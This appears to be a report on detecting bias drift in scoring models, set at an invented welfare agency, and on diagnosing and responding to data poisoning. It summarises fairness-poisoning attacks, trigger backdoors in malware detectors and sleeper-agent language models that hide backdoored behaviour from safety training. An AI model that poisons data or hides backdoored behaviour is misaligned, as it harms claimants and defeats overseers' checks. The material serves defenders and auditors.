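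The study also cannot separate the effect of the tree-based models from that of the better data and documentation introduced with them. The 2021 model included an extra adjustment to reduce regressivity. Chicago's 2024 revaluation did not use that adjustment and kept about 70% of the improvement.

Before the reform, among Chicago homes of equal price, those in neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents had lower assessment ratios. The reform reduced that difference, although the estimate is imprecise. This made treatment more equal on this measure but reduced an advantage for homes in minority neighbourhoods. At the same time, the fall in the price slope helped owners of cheap homes, many of whom live in those neighbourhoods.

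### What updates did to surgical risk models

*Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) tested whether updating a model keeps it fair. An earlier article, *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, had defined *fairness drift* as performance that drifts differently across subgroups, though Liu credits the 2025 paper with introducing the term.

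Davis and colleagues studied 1.74 million operations at American veterans' hospitals. They trained models on cases from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then measured the models' performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The models did not use race as an input. The researchers ran two versions of each model, one unchanged and one that software updated whenever its predicted risks moved too far from the actual rates. Like most organisations, they used results for all patients together to decide when to update a model and which update to apply.

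Without updates, the pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both Black and White patients, but it fell faster for Black patients. Updates improved accuracy for both groups but left the new gap between them in place. The accuracy gap between women and men widened in all three models when they were not updated. Updates returned this gap to near its original size in the readmission model, reversed part of the increase in the death model, and had no effect on it in the pneumonia model.

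Some gaps narrowed because the model became worse for one group. The unchanged pneumonia model's predicted risks became less reliable for men and stayed about as reliable for women. By this measure the model became fairer, but only because it had become worse for most patients. Updating it helped men more and restored the gap. Men accounted for about 91% of operations, so an update aimed at the whole population is largely an update for men. Anyone who tracks a gap should also track each group's own figure.

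The study was exploratory, tested many measures without correcting for the number of tests, and often had small samples of women. Most importantly, its updates adjusted the existing models' predicted risks, whereas the invented agency trains a new model every quarter. Training a new model could shift errors between groups more than adjusting an existing one.

### Two welfare systems in use

Amsterdam developed Smart Check to choose welfare applications for investigation and found that an early version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often. Developers reweighted the training data to correct this before the model went live. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) reports that the correction worked in tests, but that in a live pilot in 2023 the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The city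 then abandoned the model. A short pilot produces few cases for each group, so chance may explain part of the reversal. Applicants in the pilot may also have differed from those in the training data.

The DWP fairness analyses described earlier cover a model for Universal Credit advances that is still in use. With little extra work, DWP could make them useful for tracking drift by publishing the same ratios for the same groups every quarter. The surgical study gives DWP a reason to measure those ratios again straight after the retraining it has promised.

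### Choosing groups and a measure

An organisation can start by measuring bias for the groups that the law protects and those that have complained, then add any group whose circumstances are changing quickly. Dividing these groups further, for example into women over 55 in one region, can leave too few people for reliable figures. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that auditors who compare a single figure with a fixed limit raise false alarms about small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. The thesis proposes calculating the smallest gap that an audit could detect for a group of a given size.

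At the invented agency, a subgroup with 500 claims a month would receive about ten flags. Chance alone would move its flag rate more than 1.2 percentage points from 2% in about one month in 20. If the agency pooled a year's claims, that margin would fall to about 0.35 points. The agency could therefore check large groups every month and small ones once a year.

The choice of measure depends partly on how soon the agency has the data to calculate it. The flag rate is available on the day the model produces its list. If investigations take three months, the false positive rate for April is not available until July, so an alarm based on it will be at least three months late. A third measure, the share of flagged claims that turn out to be fraudulent, can be calculated from the flagged claims alone. In the earlier example it was 71% for group A and 56% for group B, which suggests that the model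 was flagging group B on weaker evidence. However, this comparison assumes that investigators judge both groups alike.

Measuring missed frauds takes much more work, because the agency knows the outcomes only for people it investigated. Suppose it investigates an extra 1,800 randomly chosen unflagged claims from each group over a year. This would take all its investigators nearly two months. They would probably find about 33 frauds in group A and 28 in group B, from which the agency could estimate the gap in true positive rates at 10 percentage points, plus or minus about 13. Even that would not be enough to establish that the gap exists, so a small agency would do better to watch flag rates and use the random sample mainly to weaken the feedback loop.

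### When nobody recorded the group

Many organisations never ask about ethnicity or disability. They can invite people to report these voluntarily, but those who answer may differ from those who don't. They can also infer a person's group from a name or an address. Liu repeated the Chicago analysis with race inferred from sellers' surnames, and had usable data for 101,256 of the 176,567 sales. The estimated effects had the same direction but were smaller and less precise.

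Errors in the inferred group usually make a gap look smaller. If a name-based method assigned 10% of each of the agency's groups to the wrong group, the flag-rate gap of 1.0 percentage point would appear as 0.75. The agency can still follow a trend if the error is constant. But if the method gets better or worse over time, the measured gap will drift even if the real gap stays the same. The agency should therefore keep the method unchanged and, if it has to replace it, recalculate the earlier months with the new one.

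### A cumulative-sum alarm

A gap that grows a little each month is easy to overlook, because each figure is close to the last. A *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, adds up the excess over a baseline month after month. It subtracts a small allowance for ordinary variation each time and sounds an alarm when the total passes a threshold:

total this month = max( 0, last month's total + this month's gap − baseline − allowance )

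Suppose the invented agency's flag-rate gap was 0.33 percentage points five months before the month in the first example, and then grew by 0.13 points a month. Each month, about 27 more of the 2,000 flags fall on group B than the month before, and about 27 fewer on group A. The agency uses an allowance of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.5.

| Month | Flag-rate gap | Gap − baseline − allowance | Running total | Change in gap since last month |
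|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | | 0 | |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.90 (alarm) | 0.13 |

The alarm sounds in month four, by which time group B has received about 270 more flags than it would have at the starting gap. With only one review, at the end of the year, that number would be about 2,100. A rule that triggers only when the gap jumps by 0.3 points in one month never fires, however large the gap becomes.

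Real figures would be less smooth. With 2,000 flags a month, random variation typically moves the gap by about 0.1 points, so the alarm could easily come a month earlier and the jump rule might occasionally fire by chance. A simpler rule would apply DWP's upper limit of 1.25 to the ratio of the two flag rates every month. It would fire in month two, but if the gap stayed at its starting level, it would also give a false alarm in about one month in 12. The CUSUM would almost never give a false alarm if the baseline were exactly right.

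An average of six months or more is therefore a safer baseline than a single month. If the agency used one month that happened to be 0.1 points too low, the error would use up the whole allowance and cause a false alarm about every three years. Setting a new baseline and restarting the total after each quarterly retraining would also be a mistake. In this example, the total would reach 0.48 after three months and return to zero, so the alarm would never sound. The agency also needs a second running total for movement in the other direction.

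*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested a CUSUM of this kind as part of an evaluation across eight domains, including criminal justice, lending, healthcare and education. The evaluation focused mainly on a correction that uses a different decision threshold for each group. The correction reduced the gap in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and domain where it started above 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 where it started below 5 points. Very small groups, and thresholds fitted to the training data, explained the five failures among the large gaps.

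Narla simulated the drift in this evaluation by moving each corrected model's gap in a straight line 60% of the way back to its original size, over part of a series of 30 artificial observations. The alarm distinguished models that had never met the limit from those that met it and later exceeded it. But Narla set the size and shape of every shift in advance, so the test is weak evidence of how well the alarm would catch real drift. The limit, a gap of 10 percentage points, would also be useless at the invented agency, because the gap there would be only 6.7 points even if all 2,000 flags fell on group B.

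### What a monitor can guarantee

Computer scientists have also designed monitors with mathematical guarantees. After each decision, such a monitor gives a range that should contain the true value of a fairness measure. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguish two kinds of guarantee. A *pointwise* guarantee of 95% means the range has a 95% chance of being right at any particular moment. Someone who checks separate monthly figures for a year then has a 46% chance of seeing at least one wrong range. A *uniform* guarantee of 95% means there is a 95% chance that the range is never wrong. This suits a monitor that staff look at constantly, but its ranges are wider, so it takes longer to confirm a real change.

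Both promises depend on assumptions about how the system behaves. A monitor can always calculate the average of past decisions exactly, but Cano and colleagues prove that no monitor can predict the long-run average without assumptions, because a system might treat people one way for any length of time and then switch. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) assume that the system is a Markov chain with fixed probabilities, in which the probability of the next event depends only on the current state. If the monitor can observe only part of the state, they also assume that the system has settled into a steady pattern and that its operator knows an upper limit on how long the starting state noticeably affects its behavior. Their monitors update in less than a millisecond.

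A monitor that assumes fixed probabilities can establish that a stable system is biased, but its guarantee may fail when the bias starts to change, because the probabilities are then no longer fixed. A running average since launch is also slow to react. If the agency's gap had stayed at 0.33 for three years and then grown as in the table, the average since launch would be only 0.36 in month four, when the current gap would be 0.85. The CUSUM has no such guarantee for an arbitrary system, but it is better suited to detecting a change.

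### Slant in a language-model analyst

A language model used for analysis can also drift, becoming more favourable to a party, a country or a kind of claimant. It produces text instead of a flag, so the organisation has to score the text for slant before it can track drift.

One method is to send the model pairs of documents that are identical except for a name. An intelligence service could have the model summarize two reports of the same naval exercise, with the two countries swapped, and ask readers who cannot see the names which summary sounds more threatening. Suppose that across 400 pairs, readers pick the summary about country X 52% of the time before an update and 60% afterwards. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 45. The invented agency could do the same with nationalities in claim files. The method's weakness is that a swapped name can make a document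 implausible, and the model may react to that.

A second method uses real documents. Before seeing any summary, staff list the facts in each document that favour each side. They then count how many of each side's facts the summary keeps. This catches slant by omission, which someone who reads only the summary would miss. A third method asks direct questions about disputed subjects. NIST's evaluation of DeepSeek took this approach, counting how often models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. Such questions are easy to repeat, but a model's answers about Taiwan may not reliably predict how it summarises a shipping report.

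People disagree about whether a neutral answer should give both sides equal space, follow the weight of expert opinion, match the range of public views or decline to judge. These standards conflict whenever the evidence favours one side. If a report contains nine facts that embarrass one government and one that embarrasses another, a summary that criticises both equally would sound balanced but misrepresent the report. The choice of questions is also disputable. An American agency compiled the test for Chinese narratives, and a Chinese agency would have compiled a different one.

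An organisation can track changes in bias without settling what counts as neutral. It runs the same documents through the current model and a frozen reference model, several times each because answers vary, and compares the results. It should do this after every update from the supplier and after any change to the standing instructions or the collection of documents the model searches. If a result shifts from 52% to 60%, the organisation should find out why, whichever figure is closer to neutral. However, the reference model may itself be biased, and some changes are correct, such as a harsher summary of a country that has since started a war.

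Many organisations will use another language model to rate the summaries, since reading 800 of them at five minutes each takes 67 hours. They have to freeze that model as well, or an update to it would look like drift in the analytic system. People with different political views should rate a sample of the same summaries. If they disagree with each other as often as with the rating model, its score is too uncertain to detect small changes.

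## Telling drift from manipulation, and responding

At the hypothetical agency, the cumulative-sum alarm went off in month four. By month six, the flag-rate gap had grown from 0.33 to 1.11 percentage points, and nobody knew why. The claims, the model, or both may have changed, and the change may or may not have been deliberate.

### Judging by speed

As a rule of thumb, the 2025 joint guidance from NSA and its partners treats data drift as the more likely cause when a system's behaviour changes gradually, and an attack as more likely when it changes abruptly and dramatically, because attackers often want a large effect quickly.

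Yet the guidance's list of innocent causes includes sudden changes, such as the switch from miles to kilometres mentioned earlier. After a merger, staff start opening files they never needed before, and a system that looks for intruders may mistake this for an attack. Damage to a sensor also has a sudden effect on any model that relies on its readings.

Abrupt changes with harmless causes are also common. Suppose the agency sees six a year, from software releases, rule changes and supplier updates, and suffers one attack every ten years. Even if every attack were abrupt, only one in 61 abrupt changes would be an attack. An abrupt change can therefore raise the probability of an attack and still leave it very low.

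Attackers can also work slowly, as those who gradually shifted Gmail's spam filter did. How sudden a change looks depends partly on when the organisation retrains its model. If a clerk falsifies a few labels every week and the agency retrains once a quarter, three months of tampering affect the scores all at once. A well-made backdoor may cause no visible change.

The best reason to look at how fast a figure changed is that staff can date an abrupt change and look up what else happened that day. This is much harder when the figure has risen gradually over half a year.

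### Poisoning that imitates drift

Some organisations let software respond to drift automatically. A *drift detector* monitors the model's errors or the incoming records, and when they have changed enough, the system trains a new model on recent data. An attacker who supplies some of that data can exploit this.

*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) uses the term *adversarial concept drift* for changes that an attacker creates in a data stream by inserting false records. When the underlying data are stable, false records can cause the system to abandon a good model. During a real change, records that contradict the new pattern can slow or prevent the system from adapting. False records also waste the time of the experts who label unusual cases, even if the experts recognise every one as false.

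The researchers simulated such attacks on 12 streams of 1 million to 9.6 million records each, six of them artificial and six from fields such as physics and network security. They mislabeled 5% to 25% of the records. With five standard detectors, the models still performed acceptably at 5% and 10%, but at higher shares many did little better than guessing. With the researchers' own detector, a neural network that learns what normal records look like and discounts those that seem corrupted, performance did not fall sharply even at 25%.

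That result is encouraging for noisy data but less so for attacks. The researchers chose the false labels at random, which resembles careless data entry more than a deliberate attack. At the invented agency, 5% would be 25,000 labels. They also describe a more dangerous attack, in which the false records form a consistent pattern, as a real change would. Outlier filters should miss these records because the records resemble one another.

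A drift alarm is poor evidence of poisoning, even when a system is being poisoned. *Online AutoML* (2026) reports that, in tests on models that protect networks of connected devices, only a small minority of a common drift detector's alarms coincided with a poisoning attack.

Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, studied attackers who must evade both a model and a drift detector. They used two collections of harmless and malicious software, Bodmas for Windows and AndroZoo for Android. A neural network classified each file, and a detector then picked the 500 most unusual files from a month's arrivals for an analyst to examine. These were about 8% of that month's Windows files and 12% of the Android ones. An attack succeeded only if the network classified a malicious file as harmless and the detector did not pick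 it.

The attacker knew 10% of the training files and could not falsify labels. Against the network alone, altering malicious files succeeded about 78% of the time with small changes and 100% of the time with large ones. Poisoning the Windows training data with 100 harmless files carrying a trigger, less than 0.5% of the total, succeeded 87% to 100% of the time, depending on how the attacker had designed the trigger.

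The detectors made attacks harder to plan. With one called CADE, larger changes could lower the success rate, because heavily altered files looked unlike anything in the training data. Adding more poisoned files could also lower it. But another detector, Transcendent, measures how far a file is from the boundary between harmless and malicious, and heavily altered files could look normal by that measure. An organisation therefore can't assume that a detector will catch a large attack.

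In these experiments, the system also retrained on the files that the detector had flagged as most unusual, so the detector helped select the poisoned data. The researchers assumed that every file added at retraining was poisoned, which made the attack easier. Even so, an agency that automatically retrains on its most unusual recent claims gives outsiders a way to influence the next model.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that when true outcomes arrive late, poisoned records can be used to retrain a model before anyone notices them. Fraudsters who imitate honest customers leave the overall distribution of inputs unchanged. The paper concludes that monitoring alone cannot solve either problem.

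### Poisoning that targets one group

An attacker can also target the bias figures themselves. Research on this began around 2020. In *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020) widened group disparities in a model trained on COMPAS, a set of Florida criminal records used to predict re-arrest. When the attacker had no access to the model and poisoned more than about 20% of the data, the effect became erratic and accuracy visibly fell. In *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020) suggested that somebody might make a government model unfair to discredit it, a motive that a threat map should include.

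In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan and Tong (2025) developed an attack that also works on decision trees. The attacker trains a copy of the model and looks for people whose predictions don't yet depend on their group alone. They then duplicate those people's records, relabel the duplicates so that one group always gets the good outcome and the other the bad one, and add them to the training data. After several rounds, the model learns to decide largely by group.

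To do this, the attacker needs the training data and the ability to add labelled records. The models in the experiments also received each person's group, in this case gender, as an input. The attack is less direct if an agency leaves the group out of its model, though other columns may still reveal that group.

Chan and Tong tested the attack on German credit records (800 training records), a drug-use survey (1,500) and COMPAS (5,771). In the comparison below, they added one poisoned record to COMPAS for every clean one. The figures are changes in percentage points, and the older attack is a version of Mehrabi and colleagues' attack chosen to preserve accuracy.

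| Model | Chan and Tong: accuracy | Chan and Tong: equalised odds difference | Older attack: accuracy | Older attack: equalised odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | −42 | +78 | −2 | +13 |
| Logistic regression | −28 | +77 | −0.3 | +34 |
| Decision tree | −31 | +78 | −1 | −5 |
| Nearest neighbours | −4 | +16 | −5 | +3 |

Chan and Tong's claim of a large loss of fairness with minimal impact on accuracy doesn't hold at this dose, since any competent tester would notice a 28-point fall in accuracy. Across all three datasets, accuracy fell by 4 to 42 points and the equalised odds difference rose by 16 to 83. The older attack on logistic regression is more worrying because it widened the fairness gap by 34 points and hardly affected accuracy.

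Outsiders could not add 500,000 false claims to the invented agency's data, but an insider could change the recorded fraud rates with far fewer false entries, because those rates depend on few findings. Group B has about 2,250 confirmed frauds in five months of claims. Adding 225 false findings would raise its recorded fraud rate by 10% but alter only 0.045% of the training data. The effect on the flag-rate gap depends on the model, and the agency could measure it by altering the labels in a test copy.

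Organisations that train a model jointly without pooling their records have less control over one another's data. *Fairis* (2026) proposes a defence for them and cites an attack that increased the disparity between groups by up to 90%.

### Finding the cause

The agency should first confirm that the gap has really grown. An analyst who didn't produce the original figures counts the claims and flags again from the source records. She also checks whether a new form has changed how claimants report their group. Random variation typically moves this gap by about 0.1 points a month, so a rise of 0.78 points is far too large to be chance.

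Staff next check the software and settings. They run 1,000 old claim forms through today's software and compare the resulting features with the stored ones. A switch from miles to kilometres would show up as different features for the same forms. Staff also list every change to thresholds and exemption rules since month zero. If they skipped this step, the next test would lead them to attribute a software fault to the claimants.

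Suppose the software and settings are fine. The analyst now runs the current claims through the frozen reference model, which was in use when the gap was 0.33. She lets it select 2,000 claims, as the current model does, and finds a gap of 0.63. The rise then splits into two parts:

due to changed claims = 0.63 − 0.33 = 0.30 points

due to the changed model = 1.11 − 0.63 = 0.48 points

The frozen model has not changed, so its gap must have risen from 0.33 to 0.63 because the claims changed. Both models score the same claims in month six, so the remaining 0.48 must come from differences between the models. The current model flags 833 people in group B that month, and the frozen one would have flagged 732.

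The split depends somewhat on the order of the comparison. The analyst can also run the old claims through the current model, which might give this result:

| Flag-rate gap, in percentage points | Claims from month 0 | Claims from month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Current model | 0.75 | 1.11 |

If the analyst starts with the model instead of the claims, she attributes 0.42 points to the model and 0.36 to the claims. The two answers differ because changing the model has a slightly larger effect on the new claims than on the old ones. The difference is small here, so she can report that the model accounts for between 0.42 and 0.48 points. If the two orders gave very different answers, she would have to look at which kinds of claim make the two models' outputs differ.

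To find out why the model changed, the data scientists retrain it, each time leaving out the labels from one source. The agency has 20 offices and a central team that compares claims with employers' payroll records. Suppose that leaving out any one office gives a gap between 1.05 and 1.17 on the current claims, but leaving out the payroll team gives 0.75. That team's labels then account for about 0.36 of the 0.48 points. The data scientists should also retrain on the full data with several random seeds, to learn how much the gap varies with the seed alone.

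A tree-based model trains quickly enough to make this practical. Retraining a supplier's language model 21 times would be impractical, but the agency can leave out one collection of documents, or one paragraph of the standing instructions, and have the model summarise the same files again.

Finally, the agency reads the change records for the suspect source. They show that since month one the payroll team has marked 900 claims as fraud because the claimants reported part-time earnings late. Of these claims, 700 are from group B.

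### Why this does not prove intent

The comparisons have narrowed the search from the whole system to 900 labels and a few people. They can't show what those people intended, because an honest error and a deliberate one can leave identical data.

| Part of the rise | Innocent explanations | Deliberate explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Changed claims, 0.30 | A factory closes; a new group becomes eligible | A fraud ring files claims that imitate group B's |
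| Changed model, 0.48 | A wider definition of fraud; a feedback loop; a poor choice of training data | False labels; a changed training program |

The payroll team might have been following a new written instruction to treat late reports as fraud. If so, the problem is the agency's policy, not sabotage. But a member of the team might instead have used the instruction as cover for singling out group B.

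Investigators can test this by drawing 200 late reports from each group and checking how the team labelled them. If the team marked 80% of each sample as fraud, it applied the rule evenly, and group B is over-represented because it has more part-time workers. If it marked 80% of group B's reports and 30% of group A's, the labelling was selective. This might still be accidental, since the payroll data may cover only large employers, where group B tends to work.

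Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as messages, payments, attempts to delete log entries or edits made in the middle of the night. The log also identifies only an account, and a colleague of the account's owner may have known the password. The agency should therefore question people before accusing them, and give the inquiry to somebody outside the team's chain of command.

### Containing the problem

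The agency should protect claimants and evidence without waiting for the diagnosis. A few hours of work at this stage can save weeks later. As soon as someone suspects tampering, staff should copy the current model, its settings, the training data and the logs to storage that the system's administrators can't change, and record a hash of each copy. They should also copy the server's memory before restarting it, because a restart erases any change that exists only there.

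Next the agency has to decide whether to keep using the model. If it switched the model off and investigators chose 2,000 claims at random each month, they would find about 60 frauds instead of 1,290. The agency could also go back to the frozen model, which might find 1,200, and cut the gap from 1.11 to 0.63 points. Going back is a reasonable first move whether the cause turns out to be drift or an attack, because it stops the newer model from doing further harm and the older one is only six months out of date.

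Before restoring an old model, staff check its hash and ask when the suspicious activity began. If the old model's training data already contained false labels, it learned from them too. In the meantime, staff should also limit how the scores are used. For example, a high score could still lead to an investigation but no longer delay a payment.

The agency can return the language-model analyst to an earlier fixed version or move its work to the fallback supplier. If neither is available, investigators can read the files themselves. At 20 minutes a file, 2,000 files would take 667 hours a month, or about 11 hours for each of the 60 investigators.

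If the agency closes only one suspect's account, it may alert an accomplice who still has access. It is better to reduce everyone's editing permissions for labels and settings on the same day, which also avoids singling out someone who may be innocent.

The replacement model needs cleaner data. The quickest way to clean it is to delete every label from the suspect source, but that can also remove true findings and leave one group poorly represented. Re-examining the 900 labels takes longer but gives better data. The new model then has to go through the full acceptance procedure, with the flag-rate gap measured before anyone installs it.

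### Does retraining remove a backdoor?

Retraining a model from scratch on clean records removes any backdoor that came from poisoned ones. Retraining a tree-based model takes little compute, but finding all the poisoned records is hard. Continuing to train the existing model is much less reliable. XGBoost, for example, can add new trees to an old model, but the old trees stay, including any branch that tests for the trigger. Clean data contain no fraudulent claims with the trigger, so the backdoor causes no errors in training and the new trees don't correct for it.

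Language models have a similar weakness, and few organisations can afford to retrain one from scratch. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The backdoors survived the usual safety training, including examples of good behaviour and rewards for it, and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training, in which testers search for bad behaviour and train the model against it, sometimes taught the model to recognise its real trigger more precisely and so hide the behaviour better.

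Later results are mixed. Yi Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, searched for a shift in a model's internal signals that produced unwanted behaviour, then trained the model to behave well despite it. This cut the success rate of some backdoors from over 95% to under 1%. As described earlier, however, the German backdoor in the 250-document study faded only slowly, and the TrojAI programme's final report calls complete removal an unsolved problem.

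These findings are compatible because the backdoors differ in how they were planted and how much training went into them. *BEEAR* also needs a description of the unwanted behaviour, which is easy to give for dangerous code but hard for a summary that slightly favours one company. In their joint guidance, NSA and its partners advise outnumbering poisoned examples with clean ones, but they note that this applies only during training, so it doesn't repair a finished model.

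An organisation that has found a backdoor in a language model should replace the model if it can. If it has to repair the model, it can use the known trigger to measure the attack success rate before and after the repair. A fall from 94% to 1% would show that this trigger now rarely works, but would reveal little about any others.

### Correcting past decisions

Replacing the model does not help the people the old one harmed. The agency can find many of them by running every claim since month zero through the clean model and comparing its selections with the old model's. If the gap grew by 0.13 points a month, group B received about 570 more flags over six months than it would have at the starting gap. If the old model caused the same proportion of the rise throughout, it caused about 350 of those flags.

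The agency first reviews the 900 people marked as fraudsters because of late reports, since a finding of fraud can cost them their benefit. An investigator handles about 33 cases a month, so reviewing all 1,250 cases would take one investigator nearly 38 months, or the whole staff about 19 days. The agency can limit the review to these cases only if it has kept each claim's features, score and model version. Without those records, it might have to review all 12,000 investigations from the period, which would take the whole staff six months.

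Australia's Robodebt scheme became far more expensive because the government left errors uncorrected for years. From 2015, officials used an automated method that spread a person's annual income evenly over the year and treated any mismatch with their reported fortnightly earnings as a debt. People with irregular work could appear to owe money when they owed nothing. The government applied this bad formula to hundreds of thousands of people, with no attacker or machine learning involved.

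In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government had to refund that money and cancel the remaining debts. It also paid A$112 million to settle the case, including legal costs, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. Together, the two settlements equal almost four-fifths of the amount it wrongly collected.

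The invented agency's problem is much smaller, but the same reasoning applies. It should immediately suspend recovery of money in all the affected cases, then review them without waiting for people to appeal. Those who most need a correction may not know that a model selected them, and some will have paid just to end the matter. The agency also shouldn't wait to find out whether anyone acted deliberately, because a claimant who lost a month's rent is owed it back either way.

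Corrected decisions also have to reach the training data. If a review clears a claimant but the database still has the old finding, the next model will learn the mistake. Reviewers should add the new finding as a separate entry and keep the original, which may be evidence.

The agency should write to each affected person and explain which decision was wrong, what it has already corrected, what it will pay and how to challenge the result. The letter needn't mention a suspect or explain how the model works. If the police ask for a delay to avoid alerting a suspect, the agency can hold back the explanation for a short, fixed period and still make the payments.

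## Legal duties, standards and outside audits

Most of the checks described so far are good practice rather than legal duties. Legislators have written much more about bias than about tampering. The European Union's AI Act covers both, but its rules for scoring systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

### Who the AI Act covers, and from when

The Act's heaviest duties apply to uses it classes as *high-risk*. The National Law Review notes that Annex III, a list of such uses, includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The list also includes decisions on public benefits and the pricing of life and health insurance, so it would probably cover the invented agency's model if the agency were in the EU. The Act does not apply to systems used only for defence or national security, so it does not cover an intelligence service's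 language-model analyst.

Most of the duties fall on the *provider*. This is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. An organisation that uses the system is a *deployer*. An agency that trains and uses its own scoring model is both a provider and a deployer.

In July 2026 legislators postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is known as the Omnibus and sets these dates:

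| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission's guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI in products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Public authorities' older systems must comply |

The articles on reassessment and monitoring were not formally postponed, but they apply only to high-risk systems, and no system will be classed as high-risk until the classification rules take effect.

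The rules do not apply to a system already in service on the starting date until its design changes significantly, except that public authorities must meet a 2030 deadline. An insurer could therefore keep an old pricing model outside the Act by avoiding significant design changes. This is a poor incentive, because the oldest model may have drifted furthest.

### What the AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 10* requires providers to address where their training and testing data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, what they are supposed to measure and what biases they may contain. The invented agency would have to justify treating 490,000 uninvestigated claims as honest. But the article does not prescribe particular checks, such as second investigations, so a false finding by an authorised investigator could pass through a well-documented process.

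The Omnibus removes one obstacle to measuring bias. EU law restricts the use of sensitive personal data such as ethnicity and health, and the original Act made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems who needed such data to find and correct bias. The exception now extends to deployers and to other AI systems, if the processing is strictly necessary and the organisation follows the safeguards. The text states that the exception creates no obligation to look for bias.

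The European Commission's *Article 15* contains the most direct duty on backdoors. It requires high-risk systems to be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data or pre-trained components. The article does not set a test that a model must pass.

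The phrase "third parties" also poorly describes the people most able to corrupt a system. An investigator who clears an accomplice's claim has permission to record findings, and a supplier that hides a backdoor in its own model is hardly a third party to it. A court might still interpret the duty as covering such people, since the sentence on poisoning does not specify who does it. Until a court rules that way, an organisation that guards only against outsiders could argue that it has complied.

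Other parts of the same article cover bias drift. High-risk systems must perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and providers of systems that continue to learn must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats shifting data and feedback loops as non-adversarial problems, separate from attacks. The distinction is reasonable in a legal text, but by month six nobody at the invented agency knew whether they were dealing with an attack or a non-adversarial problem.

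### When a retrained model counts as a new system

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new *conformity assessment*, the procedure for establishing that a system meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. Under *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage in the Act, a modification is substantial if it may affect compliance or changes the system's purpose. The article makes an exception for changes in systems that continue to learn, if the provider planned and documented those changes at the first assessment.

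The invented agency's quarterly retraining might not qualify for that exception, because the recital describes continued learning as automatic adaptation, and the agency's staff retrain and install the model themselves. Without the exception, the agency could need four assessments a year if each retraining may affect compliance. A retraining that moves errors onto group B might need no assessment if the exception applies.

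The agency could reduce this uncertainty by writing down in advance what an ordinary retraining may change. The rule might allow new records but require the same columns, the same code and a flag-rate gap within a stated band. Any retraining that goes outside those limits would count as a modification. The acceptance procedure described earlier would produce most of the evidence for the assessment.

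For all systems listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act except biometric ones, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside assessor. The Commission can change this, taking into account whether enough qualified assessors exist.

A customer that adapts a supplier's product can also become a provider. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, notes that companies whose own products are not high-risk may therefore have to help their customers comply. The Omnibus makes the required help more specific. The original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, and it can be fined for refusing.

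The fictional agency had to bargain for much of this in its contract. However, the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. Many suppliers will probably add this restriction to their terms, and agencies should look for it before they buy.

After a system enters service, its provider must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, according to *Article 72*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Liu points out that the article does not specify what should trigger a review. The original Act provided for a binding template for monitoring plans, which the Omnibus replaces with guidance. A provider could set its own trigger by committing in its plan to a review whenever a cumulative-sum alarm goes off.

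### American federal agencies and banks

The United States has no general law like the AI Act, but the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues binding memoranda to federal agencies. M-25-21, from April 2025, covers *high-impact* AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It gave agencies a year to start testing these systems before use, assessing their impact, monitoring them and offering affected people a way to appeal. An agency that cannot do this must stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

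M-25-22, issued the same day, covers purchasing. It directs agencies to avoid depending on a single vendor and to control what suppliers do with government data. Neither memorandum specifically requires a search for backdoors.

A third memorandum, M-26-04 from December 2025, implements President Trump's order against "woke AI". Agencies that buy large language models must write the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality into their contracts and obtain documents that describe the model and its permitted uses. This is the American rule that comes closest to addressing slant in language models used for analysis. But a contract term can't detect whether an update has changed a model's answers, so agencies still need to compare those answers with a frozen model's.

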